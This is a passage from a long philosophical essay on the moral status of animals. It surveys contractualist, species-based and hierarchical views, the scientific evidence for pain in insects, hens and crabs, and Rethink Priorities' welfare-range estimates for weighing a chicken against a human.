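Peter Carruthers, another opponent of utilitarianism, reached the opposite conclusion, that animals have no moral status. *The Animals Issue* (1992) defends a form of contractualism, on which moral rules are the rules that rational agents would agree on for living together. Animals can't take part in the agreement or keep to it, he argued, so none of the rules exists for their sake. On his view, cruelty to animals can still be wrong, but only because it upsets people who love them or reveals a bad character.

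Babies and severely disabled adults can't take part in the agreement either, but Carruthers gave two reasons why the rules would protect them. First, a rule that covered only rational humans would need a line between, say, a slow learner and a severely disabled adult, and people would abuse any such line, whereas the line between humans and animals is clear. Second, people love their children and ageing parents too much to keep to an agreement that left them unprotected.

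Both reasons protect the baby for the sake of other people. In a society that drew the line reliably, and where nobody cared what happened to orphans, experimenting on an orphan would break no rule. Most of us think it would still wrong the orphan, which is step 5 of the species-overlap argument. *The Argument from Species Overlap*, a thesis from Virginia Tech, also concludes that the argument is sound and that Carruthers's rebuttal fails.

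Contractualists don't have to follow Carruthers here. T. M. Scanlon, whose version is the most influential, holds that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. He considered letting a trustee object on behalf of a being that can't speak for itself. A caged hen calls, struggles and tries to get away. Like a crying baby, she can't argue her case, but if the strength of her complaint depends on how bad things are for her, it is strong, and the complaint of a shopper who would have to pay a little more for eggs is weak.

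Carruthers could reply that appointing a trustee for the hen assumes what her defenders need to prove. That is fair, but he assumes the opposite when he limits the agreement to rational agents. John Rawls's device of choosing rules without knowing who you will be has the same problem. If you might turn out to be a hen, you will ban cages, but only someone who already thinks that hens count will allow that possibility. So contractualism doesn't settle who has moral status, because contractualists have to decide that before they set up the agreement.

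On Scanlon's view, a donor could accept that hens have complaints and still give everything to malaria nets rather than animal charities, because Scanlon compares complaints one individual at a time and doesn't add them up. A child who will die of malaria without a net has a worse complaint than any single hen, and a thousand hens don't change that.

### The kind of being one is

Carl Cohen, who defended medical experiments on animals in the 1980s, argued that rights arise only among beings of a kind that can make moral claims on one another. Humans are that kind of being, so even a human who can't make such claims has rights, and a pig doesn't. Cohen accepted that people have duties to animals, such as not making them suffer needlessly. His position therefore gives animals some moral status, though it denies them rights and puts their interests far below ours.

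Singer had answered a very similar argument from the philosopher Stanley Benn before Cohen wrote. Benn said that we put the interests of severely disabled people before those of dogs because rationality is the norm for humans. He thought it would be unfair to exploit someone who falls short of that norm, like stealing from a blind man, whereas a dog's lack of reason is normal for a dog. Singer replied that neither the disabled person nor the dog is responsible for their mental level. He asked why, if it is unfair to take advantage of one individual's limitation, it is fair to take advantage of a limitation that a whole species shares.

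Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, tests the view that moral status depends on what is typical of one's species. Imagine that gene editing splits humanity into two species, A-humans and B-humans, who differ only in that they can't have children together. By an extremely unlikely coincidence of mutations, every A-human in the next generation is born with a severe cognitive disability, and so are a few of the B-humans. On this view, the disabled B-humans have a higher status than the disabled A-humans. Yet a disabled A-baby and a disabled B-baby may be alike in every way except for what happened to the other babies.

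The problem also arises with individuals far more intelligent than the rest of their species. Kagan imagines a supervitamin that turns a golden retriever into a person who discusses its summer plans and writes poetry. It is still a dog, so Cohen's principle would leave it without rights. The principle would grant rights to an intelligent alien whose species can make moral claims, but not to an alien genius whose species can't.

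Benn's example of the blind man illustrates that severe disability is often a misfortune for the person who has it, whereas being a dog is not a misfortune for a dog. That difference may give us a special reason to do more for disabled people, but it doesn't explain why the dog's pain should count for less.

### Taking the human side

Bernard Williams thought the search for a property that gives a being moral status was misguided. In "The Human Prejudice" he argued that there is no cosmic point of view from which humans are more important than other creatures, or no more important. Our values are human values, and "she's a human being" is a good reason to help someone, even though it has no cosmic significance. He thought that if wise and fair-minded aliens concluded that the world would be better off without us, a human who agreed to help them would have forgotten which side they were on.

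This permits only partiality toward our own species. Williams didn't deny that animals suffer or that their suffering matters, so the pig keeps its moral status. But we may put humans first, including a disabled adult, who is one of us. The intelligent alien also has moral status, though we needn't side with it against humans, and by the same reasoning it may put its own kind first.

People have also asked "which side are you on?" on behalf of races and nations. Williams thought the cases differ, because racists nearly always rely on false claims about the people they despise, while nobody needs an excuse for caring about humans. That may be true of actual racists, but his argument wouldn't apply to a racist who made no false claims and appealed only to loyalty, and that person would still be doing something wrong.

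A father may feed his own child before a neighbour's, but he may not lock up the neighbour's child to save money on food. If partiality to humans works like partiality to family, it may allow us to help humans first without allowing us to cage hens for cheaper eggs.

A donor may give to malaria nets out of solidarity with other humans without claiming that hens count for less. But that solidarity doesn't justify saying that a neighbour who gives to help hens is making a mistake.

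### Degrees of moral status

Unlike proponents of these views, hierarchicalists accept nearly everything that animal advocates say about moral status but dispute how much weight animals should get. Kagan argues in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics* that the features that give a being moral standing come in degrees, and that unless there is some special reason to the contrary, we should expect a being with more of them to count for more. On this view, because people have more developed minds than pigs, and pigs than fish, the same harm matters most in a person and least in a fish. In the formula, s lies between 0 and 1.

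Suppose a person and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, and we can relieve only one. Kagan thinks it matters more to help the person, and he uses cases like this to argue that mice have a lower moral status. Lloyd agrees about the case but doesn't think it shows that mice have a lower status, because the toothache harms the person in ways beyond the pain. It stops them from working, concentrating or enjoying the company of friends.

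Lloyd's alternative removes those extras. A person out walking, doing nothing in particular, stubs a toe, and so does a dog. The pains are equal, unexpected and immediately forgotten. Lloyd considers them equally important, and would help the dog if its pain were slightly worse. Readers who disagree may find it easier to imagine being a person than being a dog.

A hierarchicalist can accept the verdict on toes and still hold that status matters for serious harms. Lloyd gives a formula that would do this:

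$$D = (1 + \varepsilon)^{mh}$$

Here D is how bad the harm is morally, h is the amount of pain, m rises with the victim's status, and ε is a small positive number. Suppose ε is 0.01 and m is 10 for a person and 1 for a dog. When h is 1, D is about 1.10 for the person and 1.01 for the dog. When h is 100, D is about 21,000 for the person and 2.7 for the dog. These figures are only illustrative, but they show a drawback of the manoeuvre. The discount s now varies with the amount of pain, and it is harshest for the worst suffering, where most people feel surest that an animal's pain matters.

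Kagan's central argument starts from a view many people hold about distribution, that a benefit matters more if it goes to someone who is badly off. Even a mouse with a good life probably has far less welfare than an ordinary person. If mice count equally, we should apparently spend much of our money on them. Kagan finds this absurd and blames the assumption that mice have the same moral status as people.

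Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, call the argument highly compelling but resist it. In their example, $10 can buy either a malaria net for a person or some expensive cheese for a mouse. Suppose the net raises the person's welfare from 50 to 60 and the cheese raises the mouse's from 2 to 3. If we give priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each welfare level, the net scores about 0.67 (√60 − √50) and the cheese about 0.32 (√3 − √2), so we should buy the net even though the mouse counts equally and is much worse off. If we give more priority to the worse off by using logarithms, the net scores 0.18 and the cheese 0.41, so we should buy the cheese, and Kagan's problem returns. The argument therefore works only against unitarians who give a great deal of extra weight to the worst off.

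They also point out that we have little idea how to improve a mouse's life, and that cheese might just disturb its habitat. Most of what we could do for animals is to stop harming them, which is a less outlandish demand. Kagan's complaint that a theory is too demanding is also odd, because his first book defended consequentialism against exactly that charge.

Another of their objections is that the formula can count the same fact twice. A hen's simpler mind may give her a small welfare range, so that r is 0.1. If the same simplicity also lowers her status, so that s is 0.1 as well, her moral weight falls to a hundredth of a human's before we have even considered whether she is sentient. Kagan can reply that r measures how much is at stake and s measures how much it matters, and that one fact can affect both without contradiction. But he then needs a separate reason for the second reduction.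 Brouwer and van der Deijl imagine a villain who forces us to assign a fixed amount of pain to either a human or an animal, who will forget it immediately. It is hard to see why the human's ability to appreciate fine art would matter.

### Where hierarchicalism leaves disabled people

If minds determine moral status, a severely disabled adult should rank with the animals whose minds are similar. Kagan softens this with modal personhood, which belongs to someone who isn't a person but could have been one. A woman who lost her capacities in a car crash would be a person today if she had missed the crash, and that raises her status above a pig's, even if the pig has the same abilities. He admits that she would probably still rank below other adults, and that most people will find this hard to accept.

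For babies he relies on the capacities they are going to have. Without that, a newborn would rank no higher than many animals.

Jeff McMahan, who doubts that species matters, thinks both devices are unstable. In *On 'Modal Personism'*, he argues that someone whose genes never allowed for a person's brain could not have been a person, since anyone with the right genes would have been somebody else. If so, modal personhood covers the woman in the car crash but leaves out many of the people it was meant to cover. He also asks why a lost chance of being a person should matter more than a chance that still exists. If existing chances count too, a late-term fetus may outrank a severely disabled adult, and so might a dog, once a gene therapy exists that could gradually turn it into a person.

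Lloyd generalises the point into a dilemma. If a hierarchicalist ties status to what a being can actually do, the view gives some disabled people too low a status. If the hierarchicalist ties it to something more remote, such as what is typical of the species or what the being might have been, it is hard to see why that should matter.

Unitarians face a milder version of this problem. If r depends on mental capacities, some disabled people may have less welfare at stake than others, and a unitarian who adds up welfare would sometimes save the others first. But a unitarian never has to say that the same pain matters less in a disabled person. That seems to be an advantage, and together with the toe-stubbing case it favours setting s at 1 on balance, though hierarchicalism is still a reasonable view.

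A cruder hierarchy might avoid some of these difficulties. Kagan thinks people would handle a finely graded scale badly, and expects the best workable rules to have about half a dozen levels. In a ranking he offers only as an illustration, great apes, dolphins, whales and squid come just below persons, followed by dogs, pigs and parrots, then rabbits, cows and squirrels, then fish, reptiles and most birds, and finally insects and spiders. Hens, which receive so much attention from effective altruists, would be on the second-lowest level. All ordinary adults would share a single level, so a cleverer person wouldn't outrank a duller one, and he thinks many severely disabled people might end up on that level as well.

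### Persons and other patients

Humans can also be ranked above animals without giving human pain more weight. Mikeda (2026), in *When Should We Protect AI?*, distinguishes a form of graded status in which everyone has the same protections, but they count for more in some beings, from one in which some beings have different kinds of protections. For instance, only an autonomous being can give or refuse consent, so only an autonomous being can have a right to be asked for it.

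The philosopher Warren Quinn drew a similar line between a morality of humanity, which requires us to care about the welfare of any creature that has one, and a morality of respect, which protects the authority of rational agents over their own lives. Many people's intuitions about rights fit this distinction. They think a surgeon may not kill one healthy person to save five others with the organs, but they might allow killing one rabbit to save five. Someone can hold both views and still think a rabbit's pain is just as bad as a human's.

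A view that gives people extra protection because of their autonomy can still grant animals moral status and give their suffering full weight. The extra protection has little bearing on most charitable giving, since donating to a hen welfare campaign instead of buying bed nets doesn't violate anyone's autonomy.

Rawls's account of the person is the most developed recent example. He held that the full and equal members of society are those with two moral powers, a sense of justice and the capacity to form and pursue a conception of a good life. A pig has neither, though Rawls thought that animals' ability to feel pain imposes duties of compassion on us. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) argue that neither power requires sentience, so an AI system that felt nothing could in principle be a person, although they don't think any current system has the two powers. They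 regard sentience as a poor basis for what we owe one another because, in their view, human dignity can't rest on qualities we share with shrimp. They remark that everyone agrees pigs are sentient and "it doesn't do them much good".

Kagan similarly holds that agency, meaning having preferences and acting on them, can give a being moral standing even if it feels nothing. Brouwer and van der Deijl doubt this. If preferences are defined purely by behaviour, even a thermostat might have them, and if having preferences requires a being to care about what happens to it, it seems to require sentience too.

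This dispute does not affect the argument from suffering. If Kagan or Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right, a being can count without being able to suffer. The case for pigs and hens requires only that beings that can suffer count, which can be true even if some beings count for other reasons.

The views give these verdicts on four test cases:

| View | Newborn baby | Severely disabled adult | Pig | Intelligent alien |
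|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singer | Like pain counts equally | Like pain counts equally | Like pain counts equally | Like pain counts equally, if it can suffer |
| Regan | Rights, by the benefit of the doubt | Rights, if a subject of a life | Rights | Rights |
| Korsgaard | Counts in its own right | Counts in their own right | Counts in its own right | Counts, and can help make the rules |
| Carruthers | Protection for other people's sake | Protection for other people's sake | No status | Full status |
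| Cohen | Full rights through its kind | Full rights through their kind | No rights, but we owe it some kindness | Full rights, if its kind can make moral claims |
| Williams | Humans may put it first | Humans may put them first | Counts, but may come second | Counts, but may come second |
| Kagan | High status, through its future | Below most adults, above a comparable animal | Lower status | Equal status or higher |
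| Rawls | Person, through its potential | Unclear | Counts, but not as a person | Person, even if it feels nothing |

Singer, Regan and Korsgaard can explain why the disabled adult counts by referring only to that adult. The others appeal to relatives' feelings, the adult's species, or a life the adult might have had. If none of these is convincing, we should conclude either that we owe disabled people less than we thought or that we owe pigs more, and the second conclusion is much easier to accept.

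### How much the remaining disagreement matters

The dispute between unitarians and hierarchicalists may matter less for the treatment of farmed animals than its prominence suggests. Allegri (2021), in *Unitarianism or Hierarchical Approach for Moral Status?*, calls the difference very subtle and plays down its practical relevance. Kagan, a hierarchicalist, describes our treatment of animals as "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions" and expects that his theory, once worked out, will require people at least to become vegetarian. A caged hen loses nearly everything she cares about so that somebody can save a little money on breakfast, and that is unfair even if her interests count for substantially less than ours.

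Effective altruists make a less lopsided comparison. They weigh animal suffering against a child's life, so how much they discount that suffering may well decide where the money goes.

Someone who can't decide between these theories might follow Tanner's "cautious approach". We can't be certain which account of moral status is correct, and if animals count, most of what we do to them is wrong, so excluding them takes a moral risk that we could easily avoid. This is persuasive for a shopper, who would only have paid slightly more for breakfast if she were wrong about hens. It is much less useful to a donor, because neither of her options is cautious. If she gives to hens and they don't count, children will have died for lack of nets, but if she gives to nets and hens count as much as Singer thinks, a great many hens will have stayed in their cages.

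## How likely animals are to suffer, and how much

The donor who can't be cautious about both hens and children can at least learn more about hens. Two of the three factors in a hen's moral weight are partly questions of fact: how likely she is to feel anything (p), and how much she can feel compared with a person (r). Biologists have learned a lot about p in the last twenty years. They know far less about r, and the best-known estimates of it depend heavily on philosophical assumptions.

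### Telling pain from a reflex

Almost every animal pulls away when its nerve cells detect heat, acid or pressure that could injure it. This detection, called nociception, can happen without any feeling. A person who touches a hot pan, for example, starts to pull back before it hurts. So to judge whether an animal feels pain, researchers look for signs that a reflex alone can't explain.

Some researchers look for evidence in the brain. Birds lack the layered cortex that mammals have, which made it easy to doubt that they have experiences. In 2020, however, Andreas Nieder and colleagues trained crows to signal with their heads whether they had seen a light, which was sometimes very dim. Activity in a brain region that birds seem to use for complex tasks matched what the crows reported rather than what the researchers had shown them. In fish, according to *Fish welfare in a changing world*,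 emotional states depend partly on structures with the same evolutionary origin as the mammalian cortex. But anatomy can mislead, and *The exploration of consciousness in insects* points out that chimpanzees don't talk even though they have the two brain areas that humans use to produce and understand speech.

Another test is whether an animal will put up with harm for a reward. Hermit crabs will leave a shell to escape electric shocks, but it takes a higher voltage to drive them out of a kind of shell they like. Gibbons, Versace and colleagues (2022), in *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees*, looked for a similar trade-off in 41 bees. Each bee foraged alone among four feeders, two of one colour and two of another. One pair always held a 40% sugar solution, and the other held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. After the bees had fed at room temperature,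 the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C and let the bees forage again.

When all four feeders held a 40% solution, so that the bees gained nothing by tolerating the heat, the heated pair's share of feeding fell from half to about 30%. The bees evidently disliked the heat. But the weaker the solution in the cool feeders, the more the bees fed from the hot ones. Between their first and last trips, their landings without feeding fell by more than half, so they had learned to choose by colour or position. Their decisions therefore depended on memory, and so on the brain.

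Gibbons and colleagues call this consistent with pain but not proof of it. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* explains that a trade-off shows the animal weighs one thing against another, but whether it feels anything in doing so depends on one's theory of consciousness.

Mammals, birds and fish also tend to their injuries, and people used to cite insects' failure to do so as evidence that they feel no pain. Gibbons, Pasquini and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure this, in *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees*. They touched one antenna of each of 30 bees with a probe at 65 °C. In the next two minutes, those bees groomed the burnt antenna for 6.65 seconds on average and the other for 0.75 seconds. The 28 bees touched with an unheated probe groomed the touched antenna for 1.19 seconds and the other for 0.55 seconds, a difference that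 could easily be chance. Over the full 25 minutes, though, bees groomed the touched antenna more than the other whether or not the probe had been hot, so the evidence of wound-tending comes only from the first two minutes.

People with nerve damage often find mild warmth painful, and the latest insect evidence concerns whether injured ants also become more sensitive to heat. In *Chronic pain-like responses revealed by allodynia and hyperalgesia*, Vorjans, Barrett and Czaczkes (2026) cut off one foot from some black garden ants and later put them on a plate that slowly heated up. Four days after the injury, the amputees began to hurry at 36 °C, while uninjured ants did so at 38 °C. Ants with a burnt foot hurried only at 40 °C, although they started spending more time moving at a lower temperature than uninjured ants did. This suggests that amputation makes ants more sensitive to heat, but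 the results for burns are mixed.

### Hens that preferred the painkiller

A drug that stops an animal limping may only be blocking a reflex. The evidence that the animal feels pain is stronger if it seeks out the drug only when injured.

Laying hens often break the keel, the ridge of the breastbone, and the bone may still hurt after it heals. Nasr, Browne and colleagues (2013), in *Positive affective state induced by opioid analgesia in laying hens*, compared 35 hens with healed fractures and 12 with none. Over three days, each hen spent twelve half-hour sessions in a place of one colour after an injection of either an opioid painkiller or salt water. After a day for the drug to clear, she repeated the routine with the other injection and colour. Then, with no drug in her body, she chose between the two colours seven times in a maze.

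The hens with fractures preferred the place where they had felt the opioid, and the hens without fractures showed no preference. Opioids can be pleasant in themselves, but if pleasure explained the choice, the hens without fractures should have preferred that place too. The comparison group had only twelve hens, though a later experiment on octopuses had a similar design and result. After an injection of acid, octopuses came to prefer the chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic, and octopuses without the acid did not.

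These experiments don't always give such clear results. In *Calves disbudded with local nerve block and analgesic show conditioned place aversion*, Ledger, Ede and colleagues (2026) studied 37 calves whose horn buds were burned off with a hot iron. All the calves had a nerve block and a painkiller. One group of 19 spent the six hours after the procedure in one marked pen and six hours on another day in a different one. When they were later free to roam between the two pens for half an hour, they didn't avoid the one they associated with the burn. In a second group, some calves preferred the pen where they had been burned to one where they had spent a session two days later. The researchers suggest that the painkiller had worn off by then and the pain was worse. But those calves had also watched another calf undergo the procedure in the later pen, and may have disliked it for that reason.

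In 2021 a team at the London School of Economics, led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, combined tests like these into eight criteria. Four concern the nervous system: pain receptors, brain regions that combine different kinds of information, connections between the two, and reactions that painkillers or anaesthetics change. The other four concern behaviour: trade-offs, tending a wound, learning to avoid what caused harm, and valuing a painkiller when injured. By Gibbons and colleagues' count, adult bees, wasps and ants met four of the eight before the grooming experiment and now meet five, which counts as strong evidence under the framework. Meeting five of the eight criteria doesn't mean that a bee has a 62.5% chance of feeling pain.

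### The New York Declaration and its critics

In April 2024 Birch and two other philosophers, Kristin Andrews and Jeff Sebo, published the *New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness*, a short statement of what researchers in the field agree on. The signatories hold that there is "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds, and "at least a realistic possibility" of it in all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects. They think it is irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

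Andrews makes clear that the signatories did not declare that insects are conscious. They gave no probabilities, so one of them might put p at 5% for a shrimp and another at 60%. They didn't compare any animal's pain with a human's or recommend a particular law. They also used "conscious" for any kind of experience, so a bee that saw colours but never felt pain would be conscious in their sense but not sentient.

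The Transmitter's *Premature declarations on animal consciousness hinder progress* argues that even this claims too much. People with blindsight, who report seeing nothing in part of their visual field, can still guess what is there, steer around obstacles and learn to react to threats. Plants and decapitated insects show some signs of learning. So flexible behaviour, which makes up most of the evidence for animal consciousness, can occur without experience. The article also questions the "wide agreement", since the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux doubts the case even for rodents.

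Blindsight is a problem for treating the bee experiments as proof. It is less of a problem for estimating a probability, because people with blindsight generally act much less well on what they can't consciously see. The article's author would like to believe that birds and other mammals probably do have experiences. The dispute is over whether science has established this, and a donor can reasonably put p for a hen well above a half even if it hasn't.

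### Precaution, and crabs that British law half protects

Birch's own approach is for people who must decide before the science is finished. In 2017 he proposed that where animals face serious harm, uncertainty about their sentience should not be a reason to delay affordable protection. Only one good indicator of sentience in one species would be needed to protect the whole order it belongs to. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) he calls an animal a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility and is rich enough to help people design protections. He argues that precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and that panels of ordinary citizens should judge what is proportionate.

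Unlike the formula for moral weight, Birch's approach doesn't need a number for p, so people don't have to agree on one. A shrimp either qualifies for protection or doesn't. This is an advantage when the precaution costs little, such as stunning a lobster before boiling it. The approach helps much less when the same money could save a child's life.

After the London School of Economics review, the UK Parliament recognised octopuses, squid, crabs, lobsters and their relatives as sentient in the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, alongside all vertebrates. The Act set up the Animal Sentience Committee to check whether ministers consider animals' welfare when they make policy, but the bans on cruelty are in other, older laws. The committee's *welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'* (2026) describes gaps in these laws. A researcher needs a licence to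 do something painful to an octopus but not to a crab. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering, does not cover either animal.

In a letter published on 26 November 2026 and reproduced by Veit (2026) in *Breaking News*, 126 academics and professionals asked two ministers to close these gaps. They also want a regular process for deciding when new evidence should add animals to the list, mainly with farmed insects in mind. They describe the protection as inconsistent rather than absent, since the law on experiments already covers octopuses and the rules on slaughter cover crabs.

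The Animal Sentience Committee (2026) told a parliamentary committee in February that its opinion on the gaps didn't require a government response. Ministers could still extend the 2006 Act to invertebrates by regulation, without a new Act of Parliament. Nobody in this dispute is asking for better evidence that crabs feel pain. The Animal Sentience Committee expects economic interests to affect whether the law changes, so a more thorough defence of crab sentience might not achieve much.

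### Whether suffering needs a self

A more radical objection than the blindsight one would bring p for a hen close to zero. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, thinks chickens don't suffer at all. He accepts that a chicken's brain registers damage and that this changes her behaviour. But he thinks a creature feels a state only if it has a model of itself as being in that state, because otherwise nobody is there to notice it. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren’t Conscious and I Know Why* argues that if felt pain requires that kind of self-reflection, then chickens, cows and newborn babies don't feel pain.

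The view has some support in philosophy. On higher-order theories of consciousness, a mental state is conscious only when the creature represents itself as having it. Carruthers, the contractualist who denied that animals have moral status, once used such a theory to argue that animals' pain is unconscious. According to *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness*, Yudkowsky criticised people who worry about chickens but not about GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He thinks neither is sentient, and that anyone who judges sentience by complicated behaviour should worry about both.

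Critics of Yudkowsky's theory usually begin with newborns. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no pain relief, partly because they doubted that babies could feel much. Hardly anyone would defend this practice now. Yudkowsky accepts what his theory implies about newborns, so the objection is only as strong as our conviction that they feel pain, but most people are surer of that than of any theory of consciousness.

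Severe pain also seems to drive out self-reflection. Someone passing a kidney stone has little attention left for thoughts about themselves, but it doesn't hurt any less. Yudkowsky could answer that a model of the self running in the background is enough. But then it is harder to be sure that a hen lacks one, since she has to keep track of her own body to perch or squeeze past another bird. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense* discusses his use of the mirror test, in which an animal has to recognise itself. Cleaner wrasse, small reef fish, appear to pass a version of it, because they try to scrape off a coloured mark on themselves after seeing it in a mirror. A theory that implies a wrasse can feel but a baby can't looks wrong.

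*I Really Don't Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky's Position on Consciousness* suggests that some ways of processing information produce consciousness and others don't. On this view, it is consistent to worry about chickens but not GPT-3, because chickens have neurons, as we do, and GPT-3 doesn't. The post's main objection is to Yudkowsky's confidence. He says he has never seen a good alternative to his theory, but that is evidence only about the theories he has come across.

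I think this last objection is the most useful to a donor because it doesn't require her to refute the theory. Suppose she would count a hen at 0.3 if the theory were false, and she is 90% sure that it is true. She should then count the hen at 0.03, which could still be enough to send her money to hens if the campaigns are cheap enough. She would have to be nearly certain of the theory to rule hens out, and nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to justify that.

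A milder doubt concerns r. *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* notes that people often have frightening dreams but seldom agonising ones. Fear might therefore be easier for a mind to produce than physical agony. If so, simpler animals could feel distress but not the worst kinds of pain. Dreams are weak evidence about hens, though. Evolution may have kept agony out of dreams because people who dreaded sleep would have slept too little.

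### How the Moral Weight Project estimates welfare ranges

Between May 2021 and October 2022, Fischer and other researchers at Rethink Priorities tried to estimate r for 11 farmed species. Their Moral Weight Project uses a utilitarian method, which adds up benefits to different beings and favors the larger total. It assumes unitarianism, so s is 1, and hedonism, so the range depends only on how good or bad an animal can feel. Humans can enjoy novels and worry about their pensions, but on this view such abilities widen the human range only if they make the best feelings better or the worst ones worse. Rethink Priorities suspects that they mostly add variety.

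The remaining assumption is that pleasure and pain are symmetrical, meaning that a being's worst state is as far below zero as its best is above. This affects what an improvement is worth, but not the size of the welfare range. In Fischer's illustration, the hen's range runs from −5 to +5, and leaving the cage gains her a quarter of the distance between zero and her worst state, or 1.25 points. If her range ran from −9 to +1, it would be just as wide, but the same move would gain her 2.25 points.

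Symmetry also means that a year of healthy human life covers only half the human range, from zero to the top. The earlier figure of 200 caged hens to one healthy year was based on that year covering the whole range. Under Rethink Priorities' convention, the figure would be 100.

Nobody can measure the intensity of a hen's pain directly, so the researchers looked for traits that might go with it. They began with theories about what pleasure and pain are for. Pleasure and pain might mark what matters to an animal, give it a common scale for comparing options, or help it learn. Each theory suggests that feelings could be more intense in animals with richer concepts, more complex decisions or a wider range of emotions. The team listed more than 90 such traits, including parental care, a concept of oneself, and reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward.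 Then they searched the scientific literature for evidence that each species has each trait.

Suppose there are ten traits and humans have them all. Suppose also that researchers have shown that hens have five and lack one, and have never looked for the other four. A model that counts proven traits gives the hen a welfare range of 0.5. If biologists later found two of the missing traits, it would rise to 0.7. Rethink Priorities built several models that combine the traits in different ways. It dropped some of them, one for lack of data and another because critics could say it was biased in favour of animals, and ran simulations with the rest to get a spread of results.

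Counting unknown traits against the animal lowers the estimates, but other features of the method raise them. Rethink Priorities' *The Welfare Range Table* reports that evidence of an animal lacking a trait is rare, perhaps because animals lack few of the traits or because biologists seldom publish a failure to find one. The researchers accept that their figures are probably too high for this reason, and would consider cutting them by 25% to 50%, but not by 90%.

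The models also treat each trait as either present or absent, so a hen who looks after her chicks gets the same mark for parental care as a human who raises a child for eighteen years. Rethink Priorities admits that this is crude, but sees no way to grade such differences without building in a bias towards humans. That worry is fair, but ignoring differences of degree also creates a bias, towards finding small gaps between species.

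Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where a human sees a steady glow, so they may experience more each second. The team thought there was about a 70% chance that species differ in this way to a morally relevant extent, and a 40% chance that flicker speed roughly tracks the difference, so they gave flicker speed partial weight when adjusting the ranges. They then adjusted each range for the probability that the species is sentient.

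### The published figures

Rethink Priorities' published figures already include the probability of sentience, so they correspond to p × r. If s is 1, p × r is the animal's whole moral weight, W. Multiplying the figures by p again would count the same doubt about sentience twice.

| Species | Median | Low to high estimate (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.515 | 0.005 to 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 |
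| Carp | 0.089 | 0 to 0.568 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 |
| Black soldier flies | 0.013 | 0 to 0.196 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 |

The chicken's median is eight times the 0.04 of the earlier example. It means that a chicken's best and worst moments count for about a third as much as a human's, after allowing for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person, since humans also live much longer. An animal with a range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years has a sixteenth of the capacity for welfare of a human who lives to 80.

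The high estimate for chickens is more than 400 times the low one, and the high estimate for shrimp exceeds the human figure. Some of the differences between species come from how much biologists have studied them. Rethink Priorities thinks this is largely why carp and salmon score below pigs and chickens. Its researchers also find it implausible that bees rank above salmon, but they left the ranking in because they had no principled way to correct it.

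They call their estimates placeholders. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, they think there is a 65% chance that humans and the farmed vertebrates have ranges within a factor of ten of one another. That leaves roughly a one in three chance that at least one species, such as the hen, falls outside that band.

When estimates for an animal are very uncertain, it also matters whether one uses the median or the mean. *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions* gives a slightly different version of the estimates, in which a shrimp's median is 0.029 but its mean is 0.19, because a small chance of a large range pulls the mean up. The chicken's median and mean are almost the same, at 0.327 and 0.326. So a chicken counts for about eleven shrimp if one uses medians, but fewer than two if one uses means. A donor who wants to maximise expected welfare should use the means,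 which make campaigns for shrimp look far better, though most of the shrimp's value then comes from scenarios that the researchers think unlikely.

### Other ways to weigh a chicken

A simpler method is to count neurons, on the theory that more brain cells produce more feeling. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a chicken about 220 million, so a chicken's range would be about 0.0026, less than a hundredth of Rethink Priorities' median. This may be closer to how most people feel about chickens. One problem is that elephants have about three times as many neurons as we do, so by this measure they would feel more pain than us. Most neurons in both species are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement, and people born without one are still conscious. Defenders of the method can count only the neurons that matter for experience, but then they need a theory of which ones do.

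Rethink Priorities gives neuron counts little weight, partly for such reasons, and adds that some ways of using them would raise the figures for invertebrates. It also left out the idea that a large brain contains several conscious subjects, whose number increases with the number of neurons. It did so because the idea is so controversial.

Another approach considers the size of an experience, meaning how much of it there is at one time, as well as its intensity. Scalding water hurts more on both legs than on one finger, even if every patch of skin hurts equally. A human mind might similarly hold more experience at once than a chicken's, so that the same intensity adds up to more suffering. There is no agreed way to measure size, however. If it followed the number of neurons, and a chicken's peak intensity were a third of ours, a chicken's suffering at its worst would count about 0.0009 times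 as much as a human's. If a whole-body pain fills a small mind as completely as a large one, size makes no difference and the figure stays at a third.

One can also reject hedonism and count goods such as friendship and achievement apart from how they feel, which widens the human welfare range. Rethink Priorities thinks this could cut the estimates for animals by about two-thirds but not much more, because pleasure and pain are very important on nearly every theory of welfare. That would lower the estimate for a chicken to about 0.11. A two-thirds cut would follow if these other goods made twice as much difference to a human's welfare as all pleasure and pain, and a chicken had none of them. Someone who thinks friendship matters a hundred times as much as feeling good would cut the estimates further, but would have trouble explaining why torture is bad for people with good friends.

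| Method | Weight of a chicken (human = 1) |
|---|---|
| Same range for every sentient being | Her probability of sentience |
| Rethink Priorities' median | 0.33 |
| The same, with the largest suggested cut for rejecting hedonism | About 0.11 |
| Number of neurons | About 0.0026 |
| Intensity times size, if size follows neurons | About 0.0009 |
| Felt pain requires a model of the self | 0 |

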